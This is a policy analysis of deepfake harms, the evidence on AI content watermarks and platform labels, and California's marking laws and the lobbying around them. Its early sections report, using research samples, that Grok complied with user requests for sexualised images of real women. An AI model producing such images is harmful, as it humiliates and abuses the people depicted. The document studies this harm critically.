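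Fontana and colleagues came closer to measuring the abuse itself. They collected a sample of public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after X had restricted the feature, and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 cases where a user seemed to have requested a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. A human reviewer read all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and may have consented. Without those cases, the share is 2.94%.

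X's restrictions seem to have had a real effect on the images Grok produced there. In AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* (2026), around half of the Grok images sampled at the turn of the year showed people in minimal clothing, and by mid-January the share was below 10%. This is a fairer comparison than CCDH's 65% against Fontana and colleagues' 3%, which does not show how much the restrictions cut the abuse, because CCDH counted every swimsuit and Fontana and colleagues counted only confirmed requests about real people. The restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private and outsiders could not count them.

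About 81% of the people targeted in the later sample appeared to be women. A model classified roughly 23% as private individuals, but its occupation labels were right only about half the time when the researchers checked them. Nine accounts were responsible for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so suspending a few accounts could have prevented a good deal of the abuse.

One of the targets was Jess Asato, a British member of parliament. In July 2026 she asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). Asato is a political incumbent, but a woman who holds no office would suffer the same injury.

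### Impersonation fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reported AI-related crime separately for the first time in its 2025 figures. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million, according to PPC Land. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. Most of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts AI-related investment scam losses at $632 million, out of $8.6 billion for all investment scams.

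The FBI warned that its AI figures could be too low, since victims who never realise that a voice was cloned will not mention it. Many fraud victims also report nothing. For these reasons SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That may be right for AI-assisted fraud in general, but not for deepfake fraud, because the figure also covers scams in which AI only wrote messages, and it includes the whole of each loss even if AI played a minor part. Criminals can also impersonate people without AI. Business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier by email, caused $3 billion in losses the same year, according to the FBI's IC3.

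Companies that sell protection against deepfakes publish more dramatic numbers. Sumsub, a fraud-detection firm, reported that the deepfakes it detected worldwide rose by 1,000% in 2023. *The Deepfake Challenge* (Ball, 2024) cites this alongside a vendor's figure for deepfakes' share of online fraud, which rose thirteenfold but only from 0.2% in 2022 to 2.6% in 2023. Sumsub's figure also comes from the company's own records, where better detection or new customers could raise the count even if criminals did nothing different. If a vendor projects that growth rate several years ahead, it will get an enormous sum, but that sum is a forecast and should not be grouped with money that people have reported losing.

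In the most famous case, a video call in Hong Kong, criminals used publicly available footage to imitate a company's chief financial officer and other staff. The company lost about $25.6 million. The case shows that a deepfake can fool someone even when they see and hear a colleague, a check most people would trust. A single case can't establish how often criminals attempt such calls or how often they succeed.

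### Deception in elections

An election deepfake can harm the candidate it imitates and mislead voters. During the 2024 Democratic primary in New Hampshire, a political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice in phone calls that urged people not to vote. The calls were plainly intended to deceive, but it is much harder to establish how many people stayed home because of them.

The same difficulty affects the example legislators cite most readily. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a recording spread online in which a leading candidate seemed to boast of rigging the vote. The candidate lost. The California committee writes that the deepfake "influenced" the election, but the news report it quotes shows only that the loss came after the recording. Ball adds that media outlets quickly exposed the recording as a fake but could not tell the public, because Slovak law restricts political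 coverage in the 48 hours before a vote. Ball considers it unclear whether the recording decided the result. Part of the damage may have come from the restriction on coverage, which a rule on AI would not change.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed cases that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world that year. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, for example with ordinary editing or a misleading caption. The review covers only cases that journalists noticed, so it could miss recordings shared in private messages, and it does not measure how any of the 78 affected voters.

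Ball reached a similar view in October 2024. Many experts had confidently predicted that AI would make that year a landmark for political misinformation. But after Biden withdrew from the presidential race and a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, most of the misinformation online took older forms, such as lies, conspiracy theories and real material shared out of context. Both assessments describe the tools of 2024, and AI video has improved a great deal since, so they are weak evidence about the elections of 2025 and 2026. They do show that expert predictions of electoral damage can be badly wrong, which matters when a prediction is the main justification for a law.

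### Real evidence dismissed as fake

The "liar's dividend" is what a guilty person gains by claiming that genuine evidence is fake. This harm can occur without anyone making a deepfake, as long as people know deepfakes exist and find the excuse believable. The victims include voters who cannot hold a politician to account and anyone who relies on a recording to prove mistreatment.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing scandals as misinformation. They ran five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of scandals involving real politicians, followed by a false claim from the politician that the story was misinformation, a different response, or no response. The false claim increased support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, and it worked better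 than silence or an apology. It mostly failed when the evidence was a video.

The excuse worked on text, which politicians were calling fake long before deepfakes existed, but it did little against video, the kind of evidence that deepfakes imitate. People may have become more willing to doubt video since the experiments. Participants also answered right after reading invented denials, whereas in a real scandal journalists and opponents would have time to reply. The experiments show that the dividend can exist, but not how often politicians benefit from it or how much AI has added to it.

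Courts face a related risk because either side in a case could benefit from fabricated evidence. In 2024, Ball listed this among the harms that were foreseeable but not yet demonstrated.

### Performers, injury and competition

A clone of a singer's voice can do two kinds of damage. If a fraudster uses it to advertise a fake investment, fans lose money and the singer's reputation suffers. Those people would be harmed even if the singer had never earned money from music. If someone instead uses the clone to release a new song, clearly labelled as AI, nobody is deceived, but the singer and the record company may sell fewer recordings.

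The second loss resembles what a business loses when a cheaper competitor enters its market, and governments do not normally protect businesses from that. It differs because the competitor has used the singer's own voice without permission or payment. Many people would call that unfair even if every listener knew the voice was synthetic. Still, the dispute is about who should profit from a voice, and a legislature may reasonably treat it differently from fraud or sexual abuse.

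Lost income is also hard to measure. A researcher would have to estimate what a performer would have earned without the clone, and separate the effect of clones from the effects of AI music in general, changing tastes and lower streaming payments. None of the surveys or fraud figures above measures lost income in this way. Session singers and voice actors may have more to lose than stars, since a client who wants a pleasant voice rather than a famous one can easily replace them. A right against copies of identifiable voices would do little to protect them if the replacement doesn't sound like any particular person.

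A law can address the injury, the competition or both. A law aimed at injury would protect everyone, including people whose voices have no market value, and would focus on deceptive or sexual uses. A law aimed at competition would give performers a right they could license or sell to a company, and would cover a clone even if its maker disclosed that it was a clone.

In practice, platforms can also treat commercial claims better than personal ones. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of X in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images. X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual within three weeks, while copyright reports led to fast removals, even though the harm to the person depicted was the same. The difference is probably due to legal risk, which platforms face if they ignore copyright complaints but did not then face for intimate images under US federal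 law.

### How much was already illegal

A new law on deepfakes adds little where existing law already covers the harm. In a study for the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University that generally favours free markets and light regulation, Ball concludes that existing US law often covers malicious deepfakes, and notes that the authorities had brought charges under it in many of the best-known cases. The study reviews legal rules and does not measure what proportion of actual deepfakes broke them.

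Ball also found serious gaps in state law. Some states had no right of privacy or no right of publicity, which is the right to control how others use one's identity. Some protected only public figures, some did not cover voices, and some let people sue only over commercial uses of their likeness. A law limited to commercial uses would let an actor sue over a cloned voice in an advertisement, but a schoolgirl could not use it against a classmate who made a fake nude of her for fun.

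Because of these gaps, Ball recommended new legislation in many states against people who distribute deepfakes with provable malice. An institute sceptical of regulation had little reason to exaggerate the need for it, so this recommendation is more persuasive than the study's warnings about the cost of rules for developers, which fit the institute's outlook. Ball also observed that many states' deepfake laws protected politicians but did little for other citizens. The Take It Down Act has since closed part of the gap for intimate images nationwide.

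Existing laws may also go unenforced. British law already required platforms to deal with illegal intimate images when Grok began producing them, but according to an expert comment published by the University of Oxford (2026), these obligations "appear to have gone unmet". The EU's Digital Services Act required X to assess the risks of its services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The European Commission's investigation was still unresolved in December 2026, when a separate EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect. Vergnolle questions whether adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the old ones. A new ban may be simpler to enforce than a general duty to assess risk, but regulators will still have to be willing to enforce it.

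### How a list of harms can support the wrong rule

Analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection show how legislators combine these harms. In April 2025, when it considered the state's display duties for platforms and camera makers, the committee described deepfake pornography in schools, then scams, with an example from Hong Kong, and then elections, with an example from Slovakia. In June 2026, when it analysed the amendment to the marking duties on AI developers, it described the same harms in the same order and in mostly the same words.

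Both analyses then introduce the remedy with the same claim, that many of these problems "could be resolved" with a reliable way to identify AI-generated content. This may be true of a fake recording of a candidate, where the damage depends on people believing it, but it is mostly false of sexual images. The boys who passed fake nudes of their classmates around a lunchroom knew the pictures were fake, because they or their friends had made them. On X, Grok's name appeared above every image it posted, so few viewers could have mistaken the pictures for photographs, but the women in them were still humiliated.

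The remedy suits the Hong Kong fraud only a little better. The victim was on a video call, so a rule requiring large platforms to label posts would not have helped. A mark in the fake video might have helped if the criminals' software had added one, the criminals had left it in place, and the conferencing program had checked for it.

The order of the list therefore matters. It starts with the harm that has the strongest evidence, though marking does least to prevent it, and ends with elections, where marking could plausibly help but the evidence of damage is weakest. A reader who reaches the remedy after several paragraphs about abused schoolgirls may feel that voting against provenance data would mean refusing to protect those girls.

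Nothing in the analyses suggests that a company arranged this. Committee staff often reuse background text, and one technology does cause all of these harms. The committee also admitted that no single solution exists yet. The list didn't serve every large company either, since TechNet and CCIA opposed the 2025 bill. But any supporter of a marking rule, including a company that sells watermarks, can use the seriousness of the sexual abuse cases to argue for the rule without showing that it would have helped any of the victims.

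## Whether marking and labelling content reduces those harms

A mark on a generated image can reduce deception only if five steps succeed. The generator has to apply the mark, the mark has to survive editing and upload, the platform has to read it, the viewer has to see the resulting label, and the label has to change what the viewer believes or does. Researchers have mostly measured these steps separately and know more about some than others.

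### Whether generators apply marks

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested 50 widely used image generators, found mainly through Google and Apple's App Store. Nineteen (38%) added a machine-readable mark, most often metadata, but five of these marked only some images. Nine (18%) could add a visible label. Five of those let users avoid it, in some cases by paying, so only four (8%) always applied one.

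Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Many small apps are built on models from a few developers, such as Stability AI, and images from those apps often lack the developer's watermark. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, only two of the ten systems tested produced marked images, although the companies behind the models often mark images in their own products.

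The 38% is a share of systems, not images. ChatGPT and an obscure phone app each count once, so the share of generated images with a mark was probably higher. But the sample leaves out people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

A newer test gave a better result. In September 2026, weeks after marking duties took effect in the EU, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026) made 17 images and videos with ten popular tools and found machine-readable marks in 15. The law may have helped, but the tools mostly came from large companies, which already had a good record in 2025. The test provides little evidence about small apps, which a person planning a fraud could use instead.

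### Whether marks survive

Hidden watermarks now survive ordinary handling well. A survey of security research, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), puts the robustness of Google's SynthID for images at over 99% against common edits. An attacker who knows the system can still defeat any watermark, so watermarks are much better at surviving routine cropping than deliberate removal. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) adds that detection errors increase when several tools watermark the same file, which could become common as people move pictures between AI programs.

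Signed metadata often does not survive an ordinary upload. The Washington Post tested this in 2025 with a video that carried Content Credentials, the public name for C2PA's signed records. According to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, none of the platforms it tested kept the record. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts a year later, most of the original marks had gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could read. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. Misleading pictures commonly spread when people save them from one network and post them on another, so they will often arrive without their metadata.

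A missing mark proves nothing about a file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA record as evidence of provenance "when present and silent when absent". It recommends using such records alongside watermarks, which can also contain a pointer that helps recover lost metadata.

### Whether platforms read them and show a label

Three audits have tested platforms by uploading AI-made files and checking for labels. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found labels on 169 of 516 posts (33%) across Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

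Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Some failures began with the tools that generated the content. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee but did not seem to add C2PA metadata to images from its own AI website. It instead used a format maintained by the press standards body IPTC, and LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube failed to recognise some of the images that Instagram recognised by this format.

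In the September 2026 test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%). Instagram had the highest rate (14 of 17) and X the lowest (7 of 17). Instagram's rate was 14% in the first test, but the two results are hard to compare because the second test used different tools and far fewer files, all from one account. All four platforms labelled Gemini's files, while TikTok and YouTube labelled none of OpenAI's. In March, YouTube had labelled everything from OpenAI's models.

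These audits used files with their marks intact, so they show how platforms perform when nobody is trying to deceive them. Rijsbosch and colleagues also studied ordinary posts, collecting 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and examining 500 by hand. Among the 400 that came from searches on topics such as war, floods and Donald Trump, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had a platform label. Because the sample is small, the true rate for such posts could plausibly be between 20% and 48%. The team followed the EU's definition of a deepfake, which also covers realistic fakes of places and events, and it may have missed the most convincing ones. Where view counts were available, the deepfakes in the sample, including others from searches on AI terms, had a median of 160,000 views.

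The lower rate could mean that people removed the marks, that the tools never added any, or that platforms failed to read them. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the audit cannot show which ones apply.

Platforms could also look for signs of AI in the picture itself, which would catch unmarked fakes but risk labelling real pictures as fake. In spring 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ran 15 authentic photographs of the war between the United States and Iran through five commercial detectors. Two made no mistakes, but the other three wrongly identified six, three and one of the photographs as AI-generated. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026 and lets creators remove labels based only on that system. This protects honest photographers but also lets dishonest users remove correct labels.

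A platform can apply a label correctly and still put it where few people look. In the full set of posts, every label on TikTok and X was directly visible, but only 82% on YouTube and 60% on Instagram were. The rest were in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

### Whether labels change what viewers believe and do

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans a social media post containing a misleading AI-made image. Some saw it without a label and others with one of several labels. Taken together, the labels lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. The plain "AI-generated" label in the first experiment lowered belief by 0.14, roughly enough to move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile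 of belief to the 44th.

A label saying both that AI had made the image and that it could mislead people had a larger effect, 0.34 standard deviations. But a platform can't produce that label from a watermark alone, because the watermark shows only where an image came from, and someone still has to judge whether the post is misleading.

The effect on sharing was weaker. Labels as a group lowered people's stated willingness to share by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations, but labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on sharing or other engagement. Two of the researchers had received funding from Google, one of them also from Meta, and a third later took a job at Meta. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, which limits the room for bias. It is also hard to say which result would have suited the companies, because a label that doesn't reduce sharing gives the public weak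 protection but lets a platform keep most of its engagement.

These experiments used only misleading AI images. Later studies also included true claims and real photographs, and found side effects. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,354 people, found that labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-made images. But labels also made people more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, based on two experiments with 11,044 people, also found that labels lowered belief in true posts and willingness to share them.

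The increased belief in false claims that appear with human-made pictures is a serious problem because most misinformation doesn't need AI. If someone posts a real photograph of an old flood and says it happened yesterday, the post will get no label, and some viewers will take the missing label as a sign that the claim is true.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, measured how much labelling some images increases trust in unlabelled ones. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, half with AI-made or AI-altered images and half with genuine news photographs. In the two groups that saw labels, three of the six AI images had one. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label reading "AI-generated" lowered an image's perceived authenticity by 0.091, or 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels on some images raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled ones by 0.019.

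The rise is small, but it applies to every unlabelled image. If these figures held everywhere, about 17% of fake images would need labels before the doubt labels create outweighed the trust they add to the other fakes. The 33% in the September audit is above that level. The calculation may also be too pessimistic, because the added trust seemed to go mostly to genuine photographs, which is desirable. For unlabelled AI images the rise was only 0.011, too small for the experiment to distinguish from zero.

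Not every experiment has found that labels reduce belief in false posts. The Debrief reports a study of more than 400 people in which an AI label made false posts about science more credible and true ones less so. The study is smaller than the experiments above and covers only one subject, but it is a reason not to assume that labels work the same way everywhere.

Even a label that viewers believe may not undo a deepfake's effect. In three experiments with 673 people in total, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026, *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*) showed participants a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral wrong, and warned some of them beforehand that the video was fake. The video still influenced viewers who had been warned.

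Petrova (2026) describes a similar result from politics in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. Michael Hameleers and colleagues showed more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands either a genuine speech or a deepfake, such as one in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. Most viewers doubted the deepfakes, yet their opinion of the politicians fell. Fact-checks made the videos less believable but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, so a fake released the day before a vote may matter more than one released a month earlier. The researchers ran the study in 2021 with voice actors and visibly flawed video, so better fakes might do more harm.

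In an experiment with 1,601 Americans, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labelling written messages about public policy did not significantly change how persuasive they were. A fake photograph of an event loses its value as evidence once people know it is fake, but an argument can be good whoever wrote it. Labels should therefore work better on fake evidence than on AI-generated arguments, and a synthetic video can contain both.

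### Which harms a label can reach

Labels are most useful for misleading news pictures made with a popular tool and posted on a large network. Such a picture is likely to have a mark, the platform has a fair chance of reading it, and the harm depends on people believing the picture. Labels are less useful against deepfakes of candidates, because someone who wants to damage a candidate has a reason to avoid marks, and some of the damage can remain after viewers know the truth.

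A label does little for the victim of a sexual deepfake unless an employer or relative would otherwise have thought the picture was real. The experiments above measured belief, persuasion and reputation, but none tested whether a label makes this kind of abuse less painful. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) quotes a YouTube statement that "labeling alone may not be enough to mitigate the risk of harm" and that the company will remove some synthetic media whether or not it has a label. Removal helps the victim more, and the Take It Down Act lets her demand it.

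Fraudsters can choose tools that don't add marks, and a cloned voice on a phone call never passes through a social network's labelling system. Labels could do more against fake celebrity endorsements in investment advertisements, which appear on large platforms, though even there they would mainly catch careless criminals.

For performers, a label deals with deception but not with competition from openly synthetic songs.

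### What partial coverage can still do

Supporters of marking can accept all of this and still argue that an incomplete system is worth having. Most people who make misleading pictures are amateurs who use whatever generator is available, and if it adds a durable mark, avoiding a label takes some knowledge and effort. In half of Kapoor and Narayanan's cases, the people who made election deepfakes did not mean to deceive, so they had little reason to remove a mark. A label could stop a joke from fooling strangers once others repost it. It would also leave fact-checkers more time for deliberate fakes.

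This is plausible, and platforms did label more of the posts found by searching for AI terms, whose creators were often open about using AI. However, the audits did not measure whether marks discourage people from making or posting fakes. A better test would compare how often people post deceptive images before and after a popular generator begins marking its output, and check whether they switch to another tool.

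Marks also help investigators, who can learn a great deal from finding one but nothing from its absence. A journalist who finds Google's watermark in a supposed photograph of an air strike has a strong reason not to publish it. Police who find a watermark in a sexual deepfake might learn which company to ask for account records. By the end of summer 2026, Meta and TikTok were among the companies that had recently introduced detectors, according to the European Broadcasting Union's news analysis site (EBU, 2026).

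So far, public detection tools are patchy. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies that make synthetic media, and found none at seven of them. Among the other six, only one company's detector recognised every image from its own generator. These gaps are easier to fix than the problem of open-weight models, because each company controls both the mark and the detector.

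The third benefit is to honest sources. A photographer whose camera signs each picture can later show where an image came from, which would help against a politician who dismisses it as AI-generated. Leica sold the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023. Signing requires only the participation of people who want to be believed, unlike most proposals to label fakes, which need deceivers to cooperate.

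*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis, found that C2PA's current specifications for signed records do not meet the standard's own security goals. It calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence, where an honest source most needs it. Platforms that strip the record on upload also prevent ordinary viewers from checking it. If editors or courts come to expect signed footage, they may disbelieve a witness who filmed police violence on an old phone that cannot sign it. The specifications can improve, but a law that treated a valid record as proof today would be premature.

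### Visible and hidden marks

A visible mark does not depend on the platform, so it works in a private message, on television or on a website that reads no metadata. Among 141 posts with AI-generated or 3D-rendered images or video, Rijsbosch and colleagues found 31 with a visible disclosure in the picture or video itself. On 25 of these, a platform label or the caption already mentioned AI, so the visible mark was the only notice on the other six. Fourteen of the 31 visible marks were only a small Gemini symbol in the corner, which many people may not recognise. Visible marks probably add more where platforms do no labelling, but the audit did not cover such places.

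Hidden marks leave the picture looking as its maker intended, and good ones are harder to remove than visible marks. They also let a platform add a clear label in the viewer's own language. But the viewer learns nothing from a hidden mark unless the platform detects it and shows a label.

Labels and watermarks can both be false. Anyone with an editing program can put an "AI-generated" label on a genuine video of a politician taking a bribe. A forged watermark is harder to make, but it can also produce a false result in the software that journalists use. The person who posted the real video then needs a way to correct the error. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when their human-made work was wrongly labelled as AI-generated.

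The California amendment's author worried that people would trust anything without a label. The experiments support that worry, although the measured effect is small. They don't support hidden marks as the solution, because participants saw visible labels like those platforms add to posts. If a platform shows such a label when it detects a hidden mark, viewers can still take the lack of a label on other posts as a reason to trust them.

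Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a positive label, such as "human-made", for genuine pictures. In earlier research on news headlines, adding a "verified" label to some stories removed the extra trust people had given to unmarked ones. Labelling photographs this way would require reliable provenance data, and genuine pictures without it would still have no label.

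## Watermark mandates: who must comply and whose standard becomes law

California's first marking law covered only popular AI systems, where labels have the best chance of helping. The state has since extended the duty to every developer whose system the public can use and added duties for platforms, camera makers and sites that host open-weight models. Earlier drafts show who gained and lost as the bills were revised, which is hard to see from the final text alone.

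### How California's law grew

The California legislature considered two marking bills in 2024. AB 3211 would have bound AI developers, platforms and camera makers, but it did not become law. SB 942, the original AI Transparency Act, became law and bound only developers whose systems had more than one million monthly visitors or users. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these developers had to put a latent disclosure in image, video and audio content, offer users the option of a manifest disclosure, and give the public a free tool for detecting their content. They also had to require licensees to keep the marking function, and had to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had disabled it.

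A year later, AB 853 extended the mandate to other groups. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to detect standard provenance data, tell users about it and let them inspect it, and bars platforms from knowingly removing it. Sites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly offer a system that lacks the required marks. Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must build in a latent disclosure and switch it on by default.

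| Bill | Who must act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AB 3211 | AI developers, platforms and camera makers | Considered in 2024, not enacted |
| SB 942 | Developers with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users | Law since 2024, in force from August 2026 |
| AB 853 | Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users, model hosts of any size, camera makers | Law since 2025, in force from January 2027 for platforms and hosts and January 2028 for new cameras |
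| SB 1000 | Developers of any size | Law since 30 September 2026, in force the same day |

Earlier drafts of AB 853 would also have banned software and services whose main purpose is to remove latent disclosures, but the legislature dropped that clause. The ban would have been awkward to enforce, since researchers who test watermarks also write programs that remove them. But the law now imposes a duty on every generator and doesn't ban removal tools, even though people who remove watermarks are more likely to want to deceive someone than people who run an image generator.

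SB 942 exempted products that offer only video games, television, streaming, films or interactive experiences that users did not create. SB 1000 keeps the exemption only for video games, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The April 2026 version of the bill exempted only games that could not produce images a reasonable person might confuse with reality. That condition closely matched the harm, because a picture has to look real to deceive anyone. It disappeared after what the Assembly committee called "further negotiations with industry and this committee". Removing it probably has little effect, since most games don't let players make a picture of whatever they like, but the exemption now depends on a product's industry rather than on how realistic its images are.

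### What a one-person developer must do

Suppose a student fine-tunes (further trains) an open-weight image model on botanical drawings and puts it on a public website. SB 942 would not have covered her until the site passed a million monthly users, but the text of SB 1000 that CalMatters publishes makes her a covered provider from the first visitor.

Every picture must now contain a hidden mark with the name of the company or person behind the system, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the picture. The mark can hold these details or link to a permanent web page that does. A company loses nothing by putting its name on its product, but a hobbyist who works under a pseudonym may not want her real name in every file. The Act does not specify whether a pseudonym is enough.

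The mark must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Signed metadata alone probably wouldn't qualify, because a screenshot removes it. She probably needs a durable watermark as well, either free or licensed. The whole duty applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible", which gives her some protection. However, SB 942 required the details in a mark only where this was "technically feasible and reasonable", and SB 1000 leaves out "reasonable". A small developer could have used that word to argue that the cost was out of proportion to the risk from botanical drawings.

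Her hardest task would have been providing the verification tool, which has to be free and public, accept both uploaded files and links, and let other software use it through a programming interface. SB 1000 lets her direct visitors to someone else's tool instead, as long as it meets the Act's conditions, can read her marks and is easy to reach from her site. This may save her more money than any other clause in the bill. But she can use this option only if somebody offers a suitable tool, and a third party's tool is unlikely to read her marks unless they follow a shared format.

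If she ignores all this, she owes $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so 30 days would cost her $150,000. Only the state attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for the penalty, so a competitor can't use the Act against her. Those public lawyers are unlikely to pursue a site that draws flowers, but an investor or a business customer might care that she is breaking the law.

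She also had no time to prepare. Large developers had almost two years from the signing of SB 942 until their duties began. SB 1000 was an urgency statute, so small developers became liable on the day the governor signed it. The legislature delayed the Act until 2029 for AI systems that mainly serve as assistive technology, such as synthetic voices for people who cannot speak, so it could have given small developers a few months too.

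Her position is less clear if she publishes only the model's weights (its trained parameters) and runs no website. The Act's definition of a hosting site refers to the weights of a generative AI system, which suggests that a downloadable model counts as such a system. If so, she would be responsible for marks in pictures that strangers make on their own computers, where they can delete the marking step. A court might decide that marking is not technically feasible for her. It might equally decide that she has to include working marking code but is not to blame if someone removes it.

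### What a large laboratory must do

Google and OpenAI already marked their images, so the main duty requires little new work from them. SB 1000 also removed the requirement that they offer users a visible label.

The state Senate's privacy committee said in April 2026 that visible labels would be easy to fake and could confuse people. ForensicVB, a company that supported ending developers' duty to offer the labels, wrote to the committee that abusers reportedly label real images of child sexual abuse as AI-generated, hoping that investigators will turn to other cases first. That would be a serious problem, but ending the duty does little about it, since an abuser can type "AI-generated" onto a picture with any editing program. SB 942 had only required developers to give users the choice of adding a label. The change most affects users who wanted to label their own pictures honestly and whose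 generator now drops the option.

The remaining duties place some burden even on a large company. It must offer its verification tool to the public for free instead of reserving it for paying customers. It may limit access to prevent misuse, such as testing thousands of edited images to find which edits defeat the watermark. It must not keep more personal information from the tool than compliance strictly requires.

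A laboratory that licenses its model to other companies must tell them about their obligations. If it learns that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marks, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. A licensee that gets a notice has 96 hours to restore the marks or stop using the system, and to report what it did. If no satisfactory report arrives, the laboratory must inform the attorney general. However, the laboratory has no duty to check on licensees, and by not checking it can avoid discovering violations that it would then have to deal with.

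### The dispute over open licences

The notice option was a late addition. Earlier drafts required the developer to terminate the licence. GitHub, Microsoft's software-hosting service, objected together with Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. They argued that forcing developers to revoke permission would conflict with open-source licences, which are perpetual and irrevocable so that programmers can build on each other's work without fear of losing permission later. They added that the requirement was unnecessary because the law already directly covers anyone who modifies a system and offers it to the public.

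Kühn (2026) disagreed in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, written for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software and has long criticised GitHub. He pointed out that permissive licences such as MIT's let a distributor add terms, and that the GNU General Public License already ends for anyone who breaks it. He also called the argument moot, since no widely used commercial AI system is really open source.

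Kühn is right that a developer can add conditions to a future release, but that does not help with copies already in circulation, which were released without them. His point about commercial systems was stronger when the Act covered only services with a million users. Now that the threshold is gone, the Act also covers thousands of small models whose developers chose an open licence and have no private service to protect.

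The human rights group WITNESS (2026) wanted to keep mandatory termination, arguing that a developer's marks protect nobody once a licensee has removed them, and that termination is then the only way to stop the licensee. But with no threshold, a licensee that offers an unmarked system to the public is itself violating the Act and owes the daily penalty. Termination would put more pressure on licensees that can be found, but it would not affect anonymous ones.

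The enacted text gives the coalition most of what it asked for. A developer with an irrevocable licence can send a notice and leave any further action to the attorney general. The change helps both Microsoft and the student with the botanical drawings.

### What a site that hosts models must do

From January 2027, any website or application that offers the source code or weights of generative AI systems for download may not knowingly make available a system that does not add the required marks. Hugging Face is the best-known site of this kind, but the definition has no minimum size, so a university's download page could count as well.

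SB 1000 made this ban much broader without amending it. Under SB 942, only systems with more than a million users had to mark their output, so a host had to watch for only a few well-known systems. Now every publicly available image, video or audio generator must mark its output. Most of the few Hugging Face systems that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested did not mark their images. If these systems are at all typical, a host will have many models that break the rule.

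Much then depends on "knowingly", which the Act does not define. A host probably does not have to test every uploaded model. Its duty is less clear after a user complains that a model adds no marks, or after a researcher publishes a list of such models. California's ban also lacks the complaint and counter-notice procedures of US copyright law. A cautious host may require every developer to certify that a model complies, block downloads from California, or remove any model that attracts a complaint.

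Some of the models it removes will be harmless. For example, a model that generates artificial X-rays for training medical software meets the definition because it produces images and imitates its training data, but nobody is likely to use it to deceive the public.

The size of a host's penalty is also uncertain. The clause that treats each day as a separate violation lists covered providers, large platforms and camera makers, but not hosts. A host might therefore owe $5,000 for each unmarked system, however long it stayed online, a fine that a large site could afford more easily than a volunteer project could.

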